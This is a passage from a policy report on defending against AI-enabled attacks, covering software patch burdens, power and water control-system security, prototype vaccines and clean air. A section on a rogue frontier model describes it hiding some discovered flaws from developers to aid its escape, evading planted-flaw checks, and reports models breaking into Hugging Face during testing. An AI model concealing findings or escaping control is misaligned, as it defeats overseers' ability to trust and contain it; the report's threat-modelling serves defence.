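A head start on finding flaws doesn't close this gap, because each new fix reopens it. Glasswing may even give attackers more to choose from by increasing the number of fixes. Developers can help by keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend, but this is awkward for open-source projects, whose members work in public. Secrecy only partly protects other software, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can identify fixes by examining compiled Windows programs.

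The number of fixes has become a burden. Microsoft released a record 1,413 in October (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026) reports about 1,093 more in November and describes the old monthly routine of testing and installing updates as dead. Testing updates gives attackers more time, but administrators who skip it risk causing outages.

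### Black October

About seven weeks after GLM-5.3 became public, a run of critical flaws in widely used software, including the web language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab, led to October being called "Black October". The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) describes a wave of reported attacks and a dispute over AI's role in them.

A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 was about as capable and that little had changed in the month since its release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he mostly stands by this but admits he is nervous. He now thinks "fine" understates an expensive and turbulent change in how companies handle software. He also thinks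 open models give defenders some balance, and he takes reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is working.

Lambert has a point about the predictions of disaster. Power grids and banks did not collapse when GLM-5.3 came out, and a flaw is only one of several things an attacker needs. Much of Black October was also people disclosing and fixing flaws, as defenders should. Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem* argues that a few of the flaws were urgent, but that treating every critical flaw as an emergency makes it harder to decide what to fix first.

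But a month or two of quiet is weak evidence, because victims of the breaches that Farhang and Grossklags examined took 198 days on average to notice them. For GLM-5.3, 198 days after release falls in March 2027. Lambert's claim about April is even harder to test, because GLM-5.3 arrived after the makers of the biggest browsers and operating systems had spent almost five months using a comparable model to repair their products. If the damage was modest, that head start may be part of the reason, and they would not have had it if an open-weight Mythos had been released in April.

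Z.ai draws a different lesson from the same events. It argues, Baptista and Chen report, that makers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just the partners of a few closed companies. This would help curl's maintainer more than Apple. However, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that no lab can enforce safeguards once a model's weights are public, so attackers would get the same tools. A hospital that gets the model on the same day as its attackers has no head start, and it still has to test and install every fix.

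### A rogue AI that is itself the best model

All these estimates assume that the attacker is months behind. That could be true of a rogue AI that began as an open-weight model, or of one running on stolen hardware that cannot easily improve itself. Against such an AI, defenders would have all the months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 to prepare.

Early access gives defenders no head start if the rogue AI is itself the most capable model. Its developer has to finish training it before sharing it, so the model exists before outside defenders can use it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing their capabilities, so no early-access program for other companies could have begun soon enough to help.

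Earlier repairs still help, because they reduce the number of flaws the new model can use. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. Last year's model can find 900 of them, and this year's can find the same 900 and 90 more. If defenders fixed everything last year's model found, a rogue version of this year's model could use 90 flaws. If they fixed only 12 percent of those 900, roughly the share open-source maintainers had fixed by November, it could use 882. A rogue model may need only one flaw, so isolation would still have to limit what the model could reach.

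Defenders might also use the new model to search for the remaining 90 before anyone connects it to the outside world. They would then face Demski's problem again, because they would be relying on an untrustworthy AI to design the defenses. A model that planned to escape could report 80 flaws and keep ten for itself. Those omissions would not lower Anthropic's 94.2 percent figure, which is the share of reported flaws that are real.

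Developers could check whether a new model is withholding flaws it has found by running other models on the same code, or by planting flaws and seeing whether the new model reports them. Other models would miss any flaws that only the new one can find. Planted flaws would expose a model that hides flaws carelessly, but a model that recognized the planted flaws could report them all and still withhold real ones.

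## Can power, water and communications be locked down?

Finding and fixing software flaws helps power stations and waterworks less, because their operators often cannot install the fixes. These sites run on industrial control systems, the computers that operate physical equipment. For example, a sensor measures the water level in a tank, and a small rugged computer called a programmable logic controller reads the measurement and switches a pump on or off. Operators can monitor many of these controllers and send them commands from a control room that may be hundreds of kilometers away.

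### Why the equipment is exposed

Engineers designed most of this equipment to run safely and constantly, and its owners keep it for a long time. In January 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from six other countries published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. It explains that many devices are so old that their makers no longer issue security updates. Owners also skip available updates, since installing one may mean stopping the plant. Meanwhile, they have connected the equipment to networks to monitor it remotely, predict when it will need maintenance and let suppliers fix faults without a visit.

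Some controllers can be reached from the open internet. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that an Iranian-linked group has disrupted controllers at American water, energy and local government sites since at least March 2026. The attackers connected to badly configured controllers with the manufacturers' own programming software, so finding more software bugs might not have stopped them. They disabled shutdown and alarm functions, which let equipment enter unsafe conditions without warning. A few victims suffered disruption and financial loss. An earlier campaign that began in November 2023 compromised at least 75 devices.

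The most useful remedies are simple. Owners can take controllers off the internet, and some Rockwell models have a physical switch that blocks remote reprogramming when set to "run". CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) with the FBI and two other agencies. Ten months before the 2026 disruptions, it urged operators to act, but some evidently did not.

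### The Ukrainian blackouts

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers by opening circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes operators watching their cursors move across the screen by themselves. The attackers also disabled the devices that carried commands to the breakers, wiped hard drives, cut backup power to phone systems and jammed one company's call center for three hours.

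Engineers drove to the substations and operated them by hand. They restored power in six hours according to this report, or in under four according to the laboratory's earlier case study. Remote control took far longer to restore, and the three companies were still running the substations manually more than two months later.

The attackers had probably got in through deceptive emails in May 2014, 575 days before the blackout, and none of the victims noticed them. Another Ukrainian power company found an intruder months before the blackout. It failed to remove the intruder completely, but the trouble it caused the intruder may have spared the company from the attack.

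A second attack, in December 2016, hit a single transmission substation and cut off 200 megawatts of demand. Staff again switched to manual operation and restored power in an hour and a quarter. This time the malware could map the control network and issue commands by itself. Attackers could therefore adapt it for other companies that use the same protocols, without steering each intrusion by hand.

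Manual repair worked in Ukraine partly because the attacks were small. If each substation takes a crew three hours, including travel, ten crews can restore 50 substations in 15 hours. If an attacker opens the breakers at 1,000 substations, the same crews would need 300 hours, or 12.5 days of round-the-clock work. A rogue AI running many copies of itself could attack that many substations more easily than a human team could.

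### Intruders who are already inside

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state hacking group that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water organizations. In February 2024, US agencies reported that it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. They concluded that it was preparing to sabotage infrastructure in a crisis, because its choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying.

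CISA responded in May 2026 with its CI Fortify initiative. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency tells operators to assume that, in a conflict, attackers will already have some access to their control systems, and that phone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable. A stronger outer boundary doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside, so operators also need internal defenses.

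### Consequence-driven engineering

*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes a method from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory. Engineers start by assuming that an attacker has every password, understands the equipment and owns all the necessary tools. They then look for the worst damage the attacker could do and try to make it physically impossible.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020) applies the method to a fictional country based on Ukraine. Baltavia wants to sell electricity abroad through three key substations and cannot tolerate losing any of them for six hours.

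**Step 1: Rank the consequences.** The team gives each possible attack 1, 3 or 5 points for its breadth, its duration, and how far it would leave the company unable to trust its own systems. The score is

breadth + 3 × duration + 2 × loss of trust.

| Attack on a key substation | Breadth | Duration | Loss of trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the breakers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Cut its communications | 1 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
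| Open the breakers and wipe the control center's servers | 3 | 3 | 5 | 22 |
| Run down the backup batteries, then open the breakers | 3 | 5 | 5 | 28 |

The last attack is the worst because the breakers and their controls need the batteries, which can take 24 hours to recharge.

In the second step, the team maps the system. It lists everything connected with the batteries, including wiring diagrams, manuals, suppliers and the staff who have access, and records where an attacker could find each piece of information.

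**Step 3 is to plan the attack.** In the example, the attacker gets into an engineer's laptop through the engineer's home Wi-Fi. When the engineer logs in to work, malware spreads to the battery controller, stops the batteries from charging properly and hides this from the operators. Twelve hours later, it opens the breakers.

In **step 4, removing the consequence**, the team takes the battery controller off the network and sends its alarms over separate wires. Staff also check the batteries regularly on a display with no network connection. The malware can no longer reach the batteries. It might still open the breakers, but that attack scored only 6, and a crew can reverse it.

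Freeman and colleagues give a simpler example of the fourth step. A controller runs the pump that fills a tank, and overfilling would be disastrous. Engineers add a float switch that physically cuts the pump's power when the liquid gets too high, so an attacker who controls all the software still cannot overfill the tank. The victims of the Iranian-linked group also had shutdown functions, but these were in the software that the attackers rewrote.

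Like a memory-safe program, a float switch passes all four tests for a defense against a fast attacker. But it prevents only the accident its designers thought of, so an attacker who can't overfill the tank could still leave it empty. Some dangers, such as a grid-wide imbalance between supply and demand, also have no simple mechanical limit.

### Air gaps and one-way links

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. The best-known attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010. It reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, most likely carried in on USB sticks. There it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the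 plant and someone to carry the worm inside, so the air gap made the attack much harder but didn't prevent it.

A less drastic measure is a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction, for example with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. A power company can use one to send readings from a substation to its head office, and no command can travel back through it. The NCSC points out that a wrong setting can't reverse the link. But a diode doesn't check what it carries, so one that points into a plant can deliver a malicious file.

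A utility that can disconnect its control systems from its office network may still be unable to run without that network. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed services that control systems often borrow from the office network, including clocks, logins, storage and backups. If a waterworks cuts the connection without replacing these services, it may shut itself down. Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States, showed how strong such ties can be. In May 2021, criminals attacked its business network, and the company stopped the pipeline for about five days, although it had no evidence that they had reached the controls.

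Operators who disconnect equipment also lose remote monitoring and much of the efficiency that led them to connect it. The Australian guidance warns that isolated systems miss security updates, and that staff will move more files on removable media, which is how Stuxnet got in. Suppliers and insiders remain a danger. A contractor may plug in an infected laptop, or a new device may contain a component that the buyer doesn't know about. The NCSC recommends dividing the plant's own network into small zones so that, for example, a sensor can communicate only with its own controller.

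Not every operator can fully isolate its systems. A grid operator with hundreds of scattered sites may have to use a phone company's lines. Encryption stops others from reading or altering commands on those lines, but it does not help if the lines fail.

### Spare transformers

Manual operation restores power only if the equipment still works. The 2015 attack did little physical damage, but software can do more. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by repeatedly reconnecting it to the grid out of step.

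Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for long-distance lines, would be the hardest equipment to replace. A 2024 report by a presidential advisory council, cited by Utility Dive, put the average wait for a transformer at 120 weeks, up from about 50 in 2021, and the longest at 210. In the second quarter of 2025, the wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 for those that connect power stations to the grid, according to EE Power's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

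Keeping spare transformers is difficult. Pereira (2026), in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a presentation for the US Department of Energy, notes that the biggest weigh around 400 tons and that manufacturers make only about 1.3 large transformers per design. At that rate, a utility with 100 large transformers would need about 77 spares to have an exact match for each, though a similar model can sometimes fill in. The department is backing research into flexible transformers that could replace several designs. It chose nine projects in December 2024 and was still negotiating the awards in April 2026.

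*DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that some utilities can't afford to buy and move spare large transformers. Utilities can share spares, and the GAO recommended that the Department of Energy plan how to include smaller companies. Sharing works well if a storm hits one region, but less well if an attacker damages transformers in many places at once.

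### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. To recover from a total blackout, a process called a black start, operators begin with the few stations that can start without outside power, such as some hydroelectric plants. They send power from the first station along a line to start a second, then reconnect customers in small blocks. If they add too many at once, the restarted section can collapse again.

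Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, in a blackout that investigators did not attribute to an attack. Operators took about 16 hours to restore Spain's high-voltage grid, using hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco. A country whose neighbors were also under attack would have less help. After a cyberattack, malware might remain in the control systems, and operators would have to remove it or work around it before they could trust their screens.

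### What the rules require

Much of the advice on isolation is voluntary. The NCSC describes its principles as goals rather than minimum requirements. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) says CI Fortify is not binding either, though the law firm expects it to influence lawsuits and insurance disputes after an incident.

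Binding rules exist, but they leave gaps. US reliability standards require large grid operators to control access to important systems and plan for a black start. The standards generally exclude local distribution, which attackers hit in Ukraine in 2015. American water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks and write an emergency plan. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspect waterworks, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water associations sued. The EU's NIS2 directive requires energy, water and telecom companies to manage cyber risks and plan for keeping services going, but it sets no minimum time that they must be able to run disconnected. An EU regulation on grid emergencies does set a minimum for the phone systems needed to restore power, which must work for at least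 24 hours without an outside power supply.

CISA's goal for the next few years is for operators to be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months". It began its first assessments of operators in spring 2026, after layoffs, retirements and forced relocations at the regional offices that help carry them out. The threat may arrive before operators reach that goal, since *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance thought AI models specialized for cyberattacks were only months away.

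### How long services can run without networks

The Ukrainian figure in this table comes from experience. The others are rough estimates and assume that the equipment is undamaged.

| Service | Time without outside networks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Local power distribution | Over two months in Ukraine | Crews to operate substations |
| Balancing a national grid | Perhaps days, by phone or radio and with some customers cut off | Coordination between power stations |
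| Water treatment and pumping | Days to weeks | Trained staff, chemicals and generator fuel |
| Mobile phone and internet service | None, because the service is a network | Cell-site batteries, which often last only hours in a blackout |

Staffing may be the weakest point in the first three rows. In the Baltavia example, the company has saved money by employing only enough field workers to run a few substations by hand at once. People also forget how to run a plant manually if they never do it. CISA recommends practicing the switch to manual operation, but a utility that wants to operate manually for weeks also has to pay for people it doesn't need on a normal day.

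Operators can protect public communications by adding alternative routes and backup power, and by giving repair crews radios that don't depend on the phone network, but not by disconnecting them. The radios matter because power and communications depend on each other. Cell sites need electricity within hours of an outage, and the crews restoring it need a way to coordinate.

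## Can vaccines and drugs be ready before the pathogen is known?

Unlike a water company, which knows which pumps it has to protect, vaccine developers preparing for a biological attack do not know which pathogen they will face, and most vaccines train the immune system to recognize one particular virus. Developers can still do much of the work beforehand on a relative of the future pathogen, then finish the vaccine when the real one appears. They can also look for vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses.

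### Prototype vaccines

About 25 virus families infect people, according to the *100 Days Mission* of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. Viruses in the same family usually have similar proteins, so the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) proposed studying one or more "prototype pathogens" from each family that might cause a pandemic. According to *Trimming tiers*, researchers can apply what they learn from these stand-ins to the rest of the family.

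Anthony Fauci, who led NIAID until 2022, explains the approach in an interview, *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*:

1. Choose the seven or eight most likely virus families.
2. Make a vaccine against a prototype from each, and check in a small trial that it produces a suitable immune response.
3. When a related virus appears, change the vaccine to match it.
4. Rely on the earlier trial and go straight to testing whether the new version prevents disease.

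Work on Nipah, a deadly virus carried by bats, illustrates the third step. One of Nipah's surface proteins changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and a vaccine works better if it presents the earlier shape. *Structure-Based Design of Nipah Virus Vaccines* describes mutations that lock the protein in that shape. When the researchers copied these mutations into the proteins of two related viruses, Hendra and Cedar, the proteins formed fairly well, but each did better with a slightly different set, so the prototype was a good starting point that still needed revision.

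Coronavirus researchers had a head start in 2020 because of two earlier outbreaks, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012. They already knew that a vaccine should target the spike protein. By 2017, NIAID scientists and their partners had found two small changes that held the MERS spike in the right shape, and both Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used the same changes in their COVID-19 vaccines. The University of Oxford had also tested a MERS vaccine in people, using the same carrier virus it later used for its COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna injected its first volunteer 65 days after Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome.

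CEPI wants a library of such prototypes. *100-Day Mission for Future Pandemic Vaccines* lists the virus families CEPI concentrates on, including those of Ebola, Nipah and dengue. According to *Public health round-up*, CEPI and the World Health Organization (WHO) called in July 2024 for research on entire families, regardless of their apparent pandemic risk. This breadth matters more against a deliberate attack than against a natural outbreak, because an attacker need not use the virus most likely to spread naturally.

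Large gaps in coverage remain. *Viral Families With Pandemic Potential* notes that no antiviral drugs exist for the picornaviruses, which include polio and the most common cold viruses, and that the polio and hepatitis A vaccines are little help against the rest of the family. Companies have little reason to fill the library, since nobody buys a prototype vaccine until a related virus causes an outbreak. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* argues that work on Nipah should not depend on the market for a Nipah vaccine, because the results may help against a related virus that emerges later.

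### From 326 days to 100

In 2021 CEPI set a goal, now called the 100 Days Mission, of having a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic pathogen. The G7 and G20 governments support it. The fastest COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, to British authorization on December 2. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) estimates that developers could cut this to 250–300 days by combining the best existing methods, if they had already worked on a related virus.

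Getting to 100 days requires a different procedure. The table compares CEPI's plan with the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine.

| Stage | Pfizer-BioNTech, 2020 | 100-day plan | Possible beforehand | Has to wait for the pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine and make a first batch | 103 days | About 5 weeks | Prototype vaccine, production method, factory on standby | Sequencing the pathogen and adapting the vaccine |
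| Test it in people | 209 days | About 8 weeks | Trial sites, protocols, laboratory tests | Vaccinating volunteers and measuring the results |
| Authorize it | 14 days | About 1 week | Agreed criteria, safety data on similar vaccines | Weighing benefits against risks |
| Protect the general population | After day 326 | After day 100 | Reserved factories, delivery plans | Making and giving most of the doses |

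Most of the time saved comes from shortening the testing before authorization. Pfizer and BioNTech's large trial, which compared how many vaccinated and unvaccinated people fell ill, took 114 days alone. Under CEPI's plan, regulators would authorize the vaccine for the people at highest risk once it had produced a good immune response, and would then collect evidence that it prevents disease.

This is reasonable if scientists know which immune response protects people. For example, they might know that people with antibodies above a certain level rarely fall ill. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) finds that few such markers are widely accepted and that researchers agreed on no new ones in the past year. For an unfamiliar virus, regulators would have to guess or wait for a larger trial.

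A vaccine authorized on day 100 may also be in short supply. Fauci thinks developers could probably have a vaccine by then that they are fairly sure works, but he doubts they could make enough for everybody.

### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire type of Ebola, on May 15, 2026. Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026) reports 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths by November 29. The outbreak should have been a favorable test for the prototype approach, because scientists had known the virus since 2007 and a vaccine against the Zaire type was already on the market.

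Parts of the response were very fast. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that CEPI issued its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India needed only 14 days to make the active ingredient for the first trials of Oxford's vaccine, and volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case. Reaching that stage took more than twice as long in the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

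But on day 100 there was still no approved vaccine. Lurie and Kelland, who both work for CEPI, wrote that the program needed $128 million in emergency funding, and that case reporting and contact tracing were too weak to support an effective vaccination campaign. According to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), the trial testing whether Oxford's vaccine works began on November 30, 199 days after the outbreak was declared. Pfizer and BioNTech had begun their large COVID-19 trial on day 198, so the Ebola program had lost its early lead by this stage.

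The obstacle was a lack of evidence that the vaccine worked, not a lack of supply, since the Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses. If somebody had taken a Bundibugyo vaccine through its first human trials before 2026, the decisive trial could have begun months earlier. Since October, the same trial has also been testing the Zaire vaccine, which needed no development and might give some protection against Bundibugyo.

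### How many lives a faster vaccine would save

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated what the mission would have achieved in the COVID-19 pandemic. They modeled the spread of the virus in 180 countries and territories and fitted the model to each one's excess deaths. Then they simulated starting vaccination 232 days earlier, on April 20, 2020, while keeping each country's actual vaccination pace and restrictions on daily life.

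In this scenario, the earlier vaccine prevented 8.33 million more deaths by the end of 2021, an average of about 36,000 for each day gained. If countries had used the vaccine to lift restrictions sooner, it would have prevented 5.76 million deaths instead and spared the average country about 70 days of restrictions. If restrictions had stayed as they were historically, the earlier start combined with better manufacturing and health systems would have prevented 11.01 million deaths.

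The main estimate by Barnsley and colleagues keeps the historical pace of vaccination, so it generously assumes that factories could have delivered in April 2020 the doses they actually delivered in December. Fauci doubts this assumption. The estimate also leaves out China, partly because its large population would have strongly influenced the total. CEPI helped fund the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

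Low-income countries gained the least in the main scenario, with 0.41 deaths prevented per 1,000 people compared with 1.32 worldwide. Their actual vaccination campaigns were slow, which limited the benefit of developing vaccines sooner and starting the campaigns earlier.

### Drugs against many viruses

Antiviral drugs can treat people who are already infected, and some might be useful against a new virus on the day it appears. Most antivirals block part of the virus itself. Paxlovid, for example, blocks an enzyme that coronaviruses need to copy themselves. Remdesivir interferes with the enzyme that many viruses use to copy their genes, which is why doctors could try it against both Ebola and COVID-19. Other drugs act on the patient's cells, either by strengthening their natural defenses or by blocking a human protein that the virus uses. Since unrelated viruses may use the same protein,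 a drug that blocks it could in principle work against more viruses.

The trial results are mixed:

| Drug | What it acts on | Disease | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxlovid | Virus | COVID-19 | 89% fewer hospital admissions and deaths among unvaccinated, high-risk adults treated within three days |
| Remdesivir | Virus | COVID-19 | Hospital patients recovered in 10 days instead of 15 (median) |
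| Remdesivir | Virus | Ebola | More deaths than with two antibody treatments |
| Interferon lambda | Patient's defenses | COVID-19 | About half as many hospital admissions and long emergency visits |
| Celgosivir | Human enzyme | Dengue | No significant effect on virus levels or fever |

Antibodies made specifically for Ebola gave the best result. They worked better against the virus than remdesivir, a drug broad enough to be tried on it.

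Resistance is a problem for drugs that attack the virus, because viruses mutate. Amantadine used to work against influenza A, but almost all circulating strains now resist it. A virus cannot mutate a human protein, so resistance to drugs that act on the patient should develop more slowly. It can still happen, as with maraviroc, which blocks a human protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Some strains of HIV use a different one.

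Drugs that act on the patient are more likely to be toxic, because the body needs the proteins they block. An older type of interferon, used against hepatitis C, gave many patients flu-like symptoms and made some severely depressed. People with a dangerous infection may accept these side effects, but it would be much harder to justify giving such a drug to millions of healthy people who might have been exposed.

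Few new antivirals are close to use. Among its priority diseases, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found drugs in the last stage of human trials only for COVID-19, Ebola, mpox and chikungunya. One company abandoned its mpox drug to concentrate on metabolic diseases, a bigger market. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) describes a US government competition, now worth $150 million, for drugs that each treat several viruses in one family. The nine winners so far are working on the families that include dengue and chikungunya, but are still looking for promising compounds.

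### Vaccines against many viruses

A broadly protective vaccine targets a part of the virus that differs little between strains. Influenza researchers have worked on such vaccines for decades, because ordinary flu vaccines target the part that changes fastest. One candidate, M-001, combined nine fragments that many flu strains share. In 2020 its maker, BiondVax, reported that the vaccine had not reduced flu in a trial of more than 12,000 people. Newer designs have produced broad antibody responses in small trials, but no one has shown that they prevent disease across many strains.

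A successful broad vaccine would help more against a rogue AI than a faster version of the 100 Days Mission, because people could receive it years before an attack. They would then be protected without anyone having to detect the virus or authorize a treatment. A stored prototype vaccine helps only after somebody has recognized the outbreak, adapted the vaccine and approved it. But governments might find it hard to persuade healthy people to be vaccinated against an attack that may never come, since they would risk side effects for an uncertain benefit.

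### Money since 2025

On August 5, 2025, HHS, the US health department, announced that it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. An mRNA vaccine gives cells the genetic instructions for one of a virus's proteins, so developers need only the virus's genetic sequence to begin. This makes the technology well suited to a 100-day response. The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* also reports that the department had revoked a nearly $600 million contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine that May.

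Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". His department preferred platforms such as whole-virus vaccines, which it expected to stay effective as viruses mutate. It let some late-stage projects finish and continued other uses of mRNA. Madad, in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, calls the decision a reversal of scientific progress that endangers millions of lives.

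Kennedy has a point about infection, since vaccinated people often caught COVID-19 anyway. But the vaccines protected much better against severe illness and death, which matter most in a pandemic. Whole-virus vaccines may turn out to be broader, but their makers normally have to grow the virus and then inactivate it, which is a disadvantage when speed matters.

The cuts went beyond mRNA. The Secretariat reports that the United States also closed a group of antiviral research centers, and that Britain, France and Germany reduced their spending on global health. Research spending on the Secretariat's priority diseases, excluding COVID-19 and two newly added diseases, had already fallen by 29 percent in the 2024 financial year. The US government paid for over 85 percent of the work on seven of the 13 diseases, so a policy change by one government can stop most research on a virus. In January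 2026 the Secretariat concluded that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas".

US policy has since been mixed. Staff at NIAID, the institute that proposed the prototype approach, were ordered to remove biodefense and pandemic preparedness language from its website (CIDRAP, *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*). But in July 2026, federal agencies requested $53.3 billion over three years to prepare for health emergencies, compared with about $20 billion under flat funding (CIDRAP, *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*). The State Department also supports CEPI's Bundibugyo program, which is funding Oxford's vaccine and an mRNA vaccine from Moderna.

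CEPI's next strategy runs from 2027 to 2031. In September, CEPI (2026) announced pledges of $240 million from Norway and Britain, along with continued support from Ethiopia. Military budgets may be another source of money. The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), written with CEPI and RAND Europe, examines how defense and health agencies could work together on the mission.

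### A designed or unfamiliar pathogen

The Secretariat warns that AI tools for biological design could make it easier to create new or modified pathogens. A designed virus might belong to a family with no prototype, or differ so much from its relatives that the prototype is little help. The Nipah researchers had to revise their design even for natural relatives. The agent might also be a bacterium or a toxin, which a library of virus vaccines does not cover. If an attacker released several agents at once, work on countermeasures for each would compete for the same laboratories and trial sites.

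Supporters of the mission can reply that much of what it builds does not depend on the pathogen. Factories, trial sites and sequencing laboratories would be useful against almost any new virus, and developers can start an mRNA vaccine as soon as they have the virus's genome. But they still need to know which part of the virus to target and what kind of immune response will stop it. Scientists could sequence HIV in the 1980s, and there is still no vaccine. For an unfamiliar virus, 100 days is optimistic, and nobody can promise a vaccine at all.

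Even a late or mediocre vaccine could save many lives. Giving the first doses to nurses and to the crews who keep power and water running would also prevent deaths among people who were never vaccinated.

The delay does more harm when the release is deliberate. Suppose infections double every five days and nothing slows them. One infection becomes about a million in 100 days. If an attacker infects 1,000 people at the start, the outbreak reaches a million by day 50 and would reach a billion by day 100 if it could keep growing at that rate. A pathogen that spreads unnoticed at first is worse still, because the 100 days begin only when someone detects it.

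If other measures slow the spread so that infections double every ten days, the same 1,000 infections grow to about a million by day 100. That helps as much as having the vaccine on day 50, and nobody needs to know what the pathogen is.

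## Can clean air and respirators stop an unknown pathogen?

Clean air can slow an outbreak before anyone has identified the pathogen, or even noticed that people are ill. Filters catch particles by size and fresh air dilutes whatever is floating in a room, so neither depends on which virus is present. Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025), in *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, point out two further advantages against a deliberate attack. Equipment that runs every day protects people from a disease that spreads before it causes symptoms, and general protection doesn't reveal which pathogens the defenders fear most.

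An air filter that is always on passes all four tests for a defense against a fast attacker. A respirator, which seals against the face and filters the air the wearer breathes in, works against just as many airborne pathogens, but people have to know when to put it on.

### How clean air lowers the dose

An infected person breathes out tiny particles that carry the virus, and in a closed room these build up. Engineers measure the remedy in air changes per hour, where one air change is a volume of clean air equal to the volume of the room. For filters and lamps they use equivalent air changes, meaning the amount of clean outdoor air that would have the same effect on the live virus. If the air is well mixed and the infected person keeps breathing out virus at the same rate, its concentration is roughly proportional to

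1 ÷ total air changes per hour.

Going from three air changes to 12 therefore cuts the dose people breathe to about a quarter.

Opening windows can be very effective. Lerner and colleagues cite measurements from eight hospitals where open windows and doors gave a median of 28 air changes per hour, compared with the usual 12 from mechanical ventilation in high-risk hospital areas. But people close windows against cold, noise and pollution, and heating or cooling so much outdoor air is expensive.

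Filters clean the air already in the room. A high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter removes 99.97 percent of particles 0.3 micrometers across, the size that gets through most easily. The fan's airflow usually limits how quickly a filter cleans a room. A large portable cleaner that handles 500 cubic meters an hour provides about 15 air changes an hour in a small 32-cubic-meter room, but two in a 250-cubic-meter classroom.

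Ultraviolet light inactivates the virus instead of removing it. Conventional germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers aim them at the air above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometers. According to *Far-UVC light* (2018), this light can pass through a microbe but not through the outer layer of dead skin or the film of tears on the eye, so lamps can shine directly into an occupied room.

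### Far-UVC in test rooms

In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022) continuously released bacteria into a chamber with three air changes per hour, then switched on five far-UVC ceiling lamps. At the brightest setting, live bacteria in the air fell by 98.4 percent, equivalent to adding 184 air changes per hour. At a medium setting, they fell by 92 percent, equivalent to adding 35.

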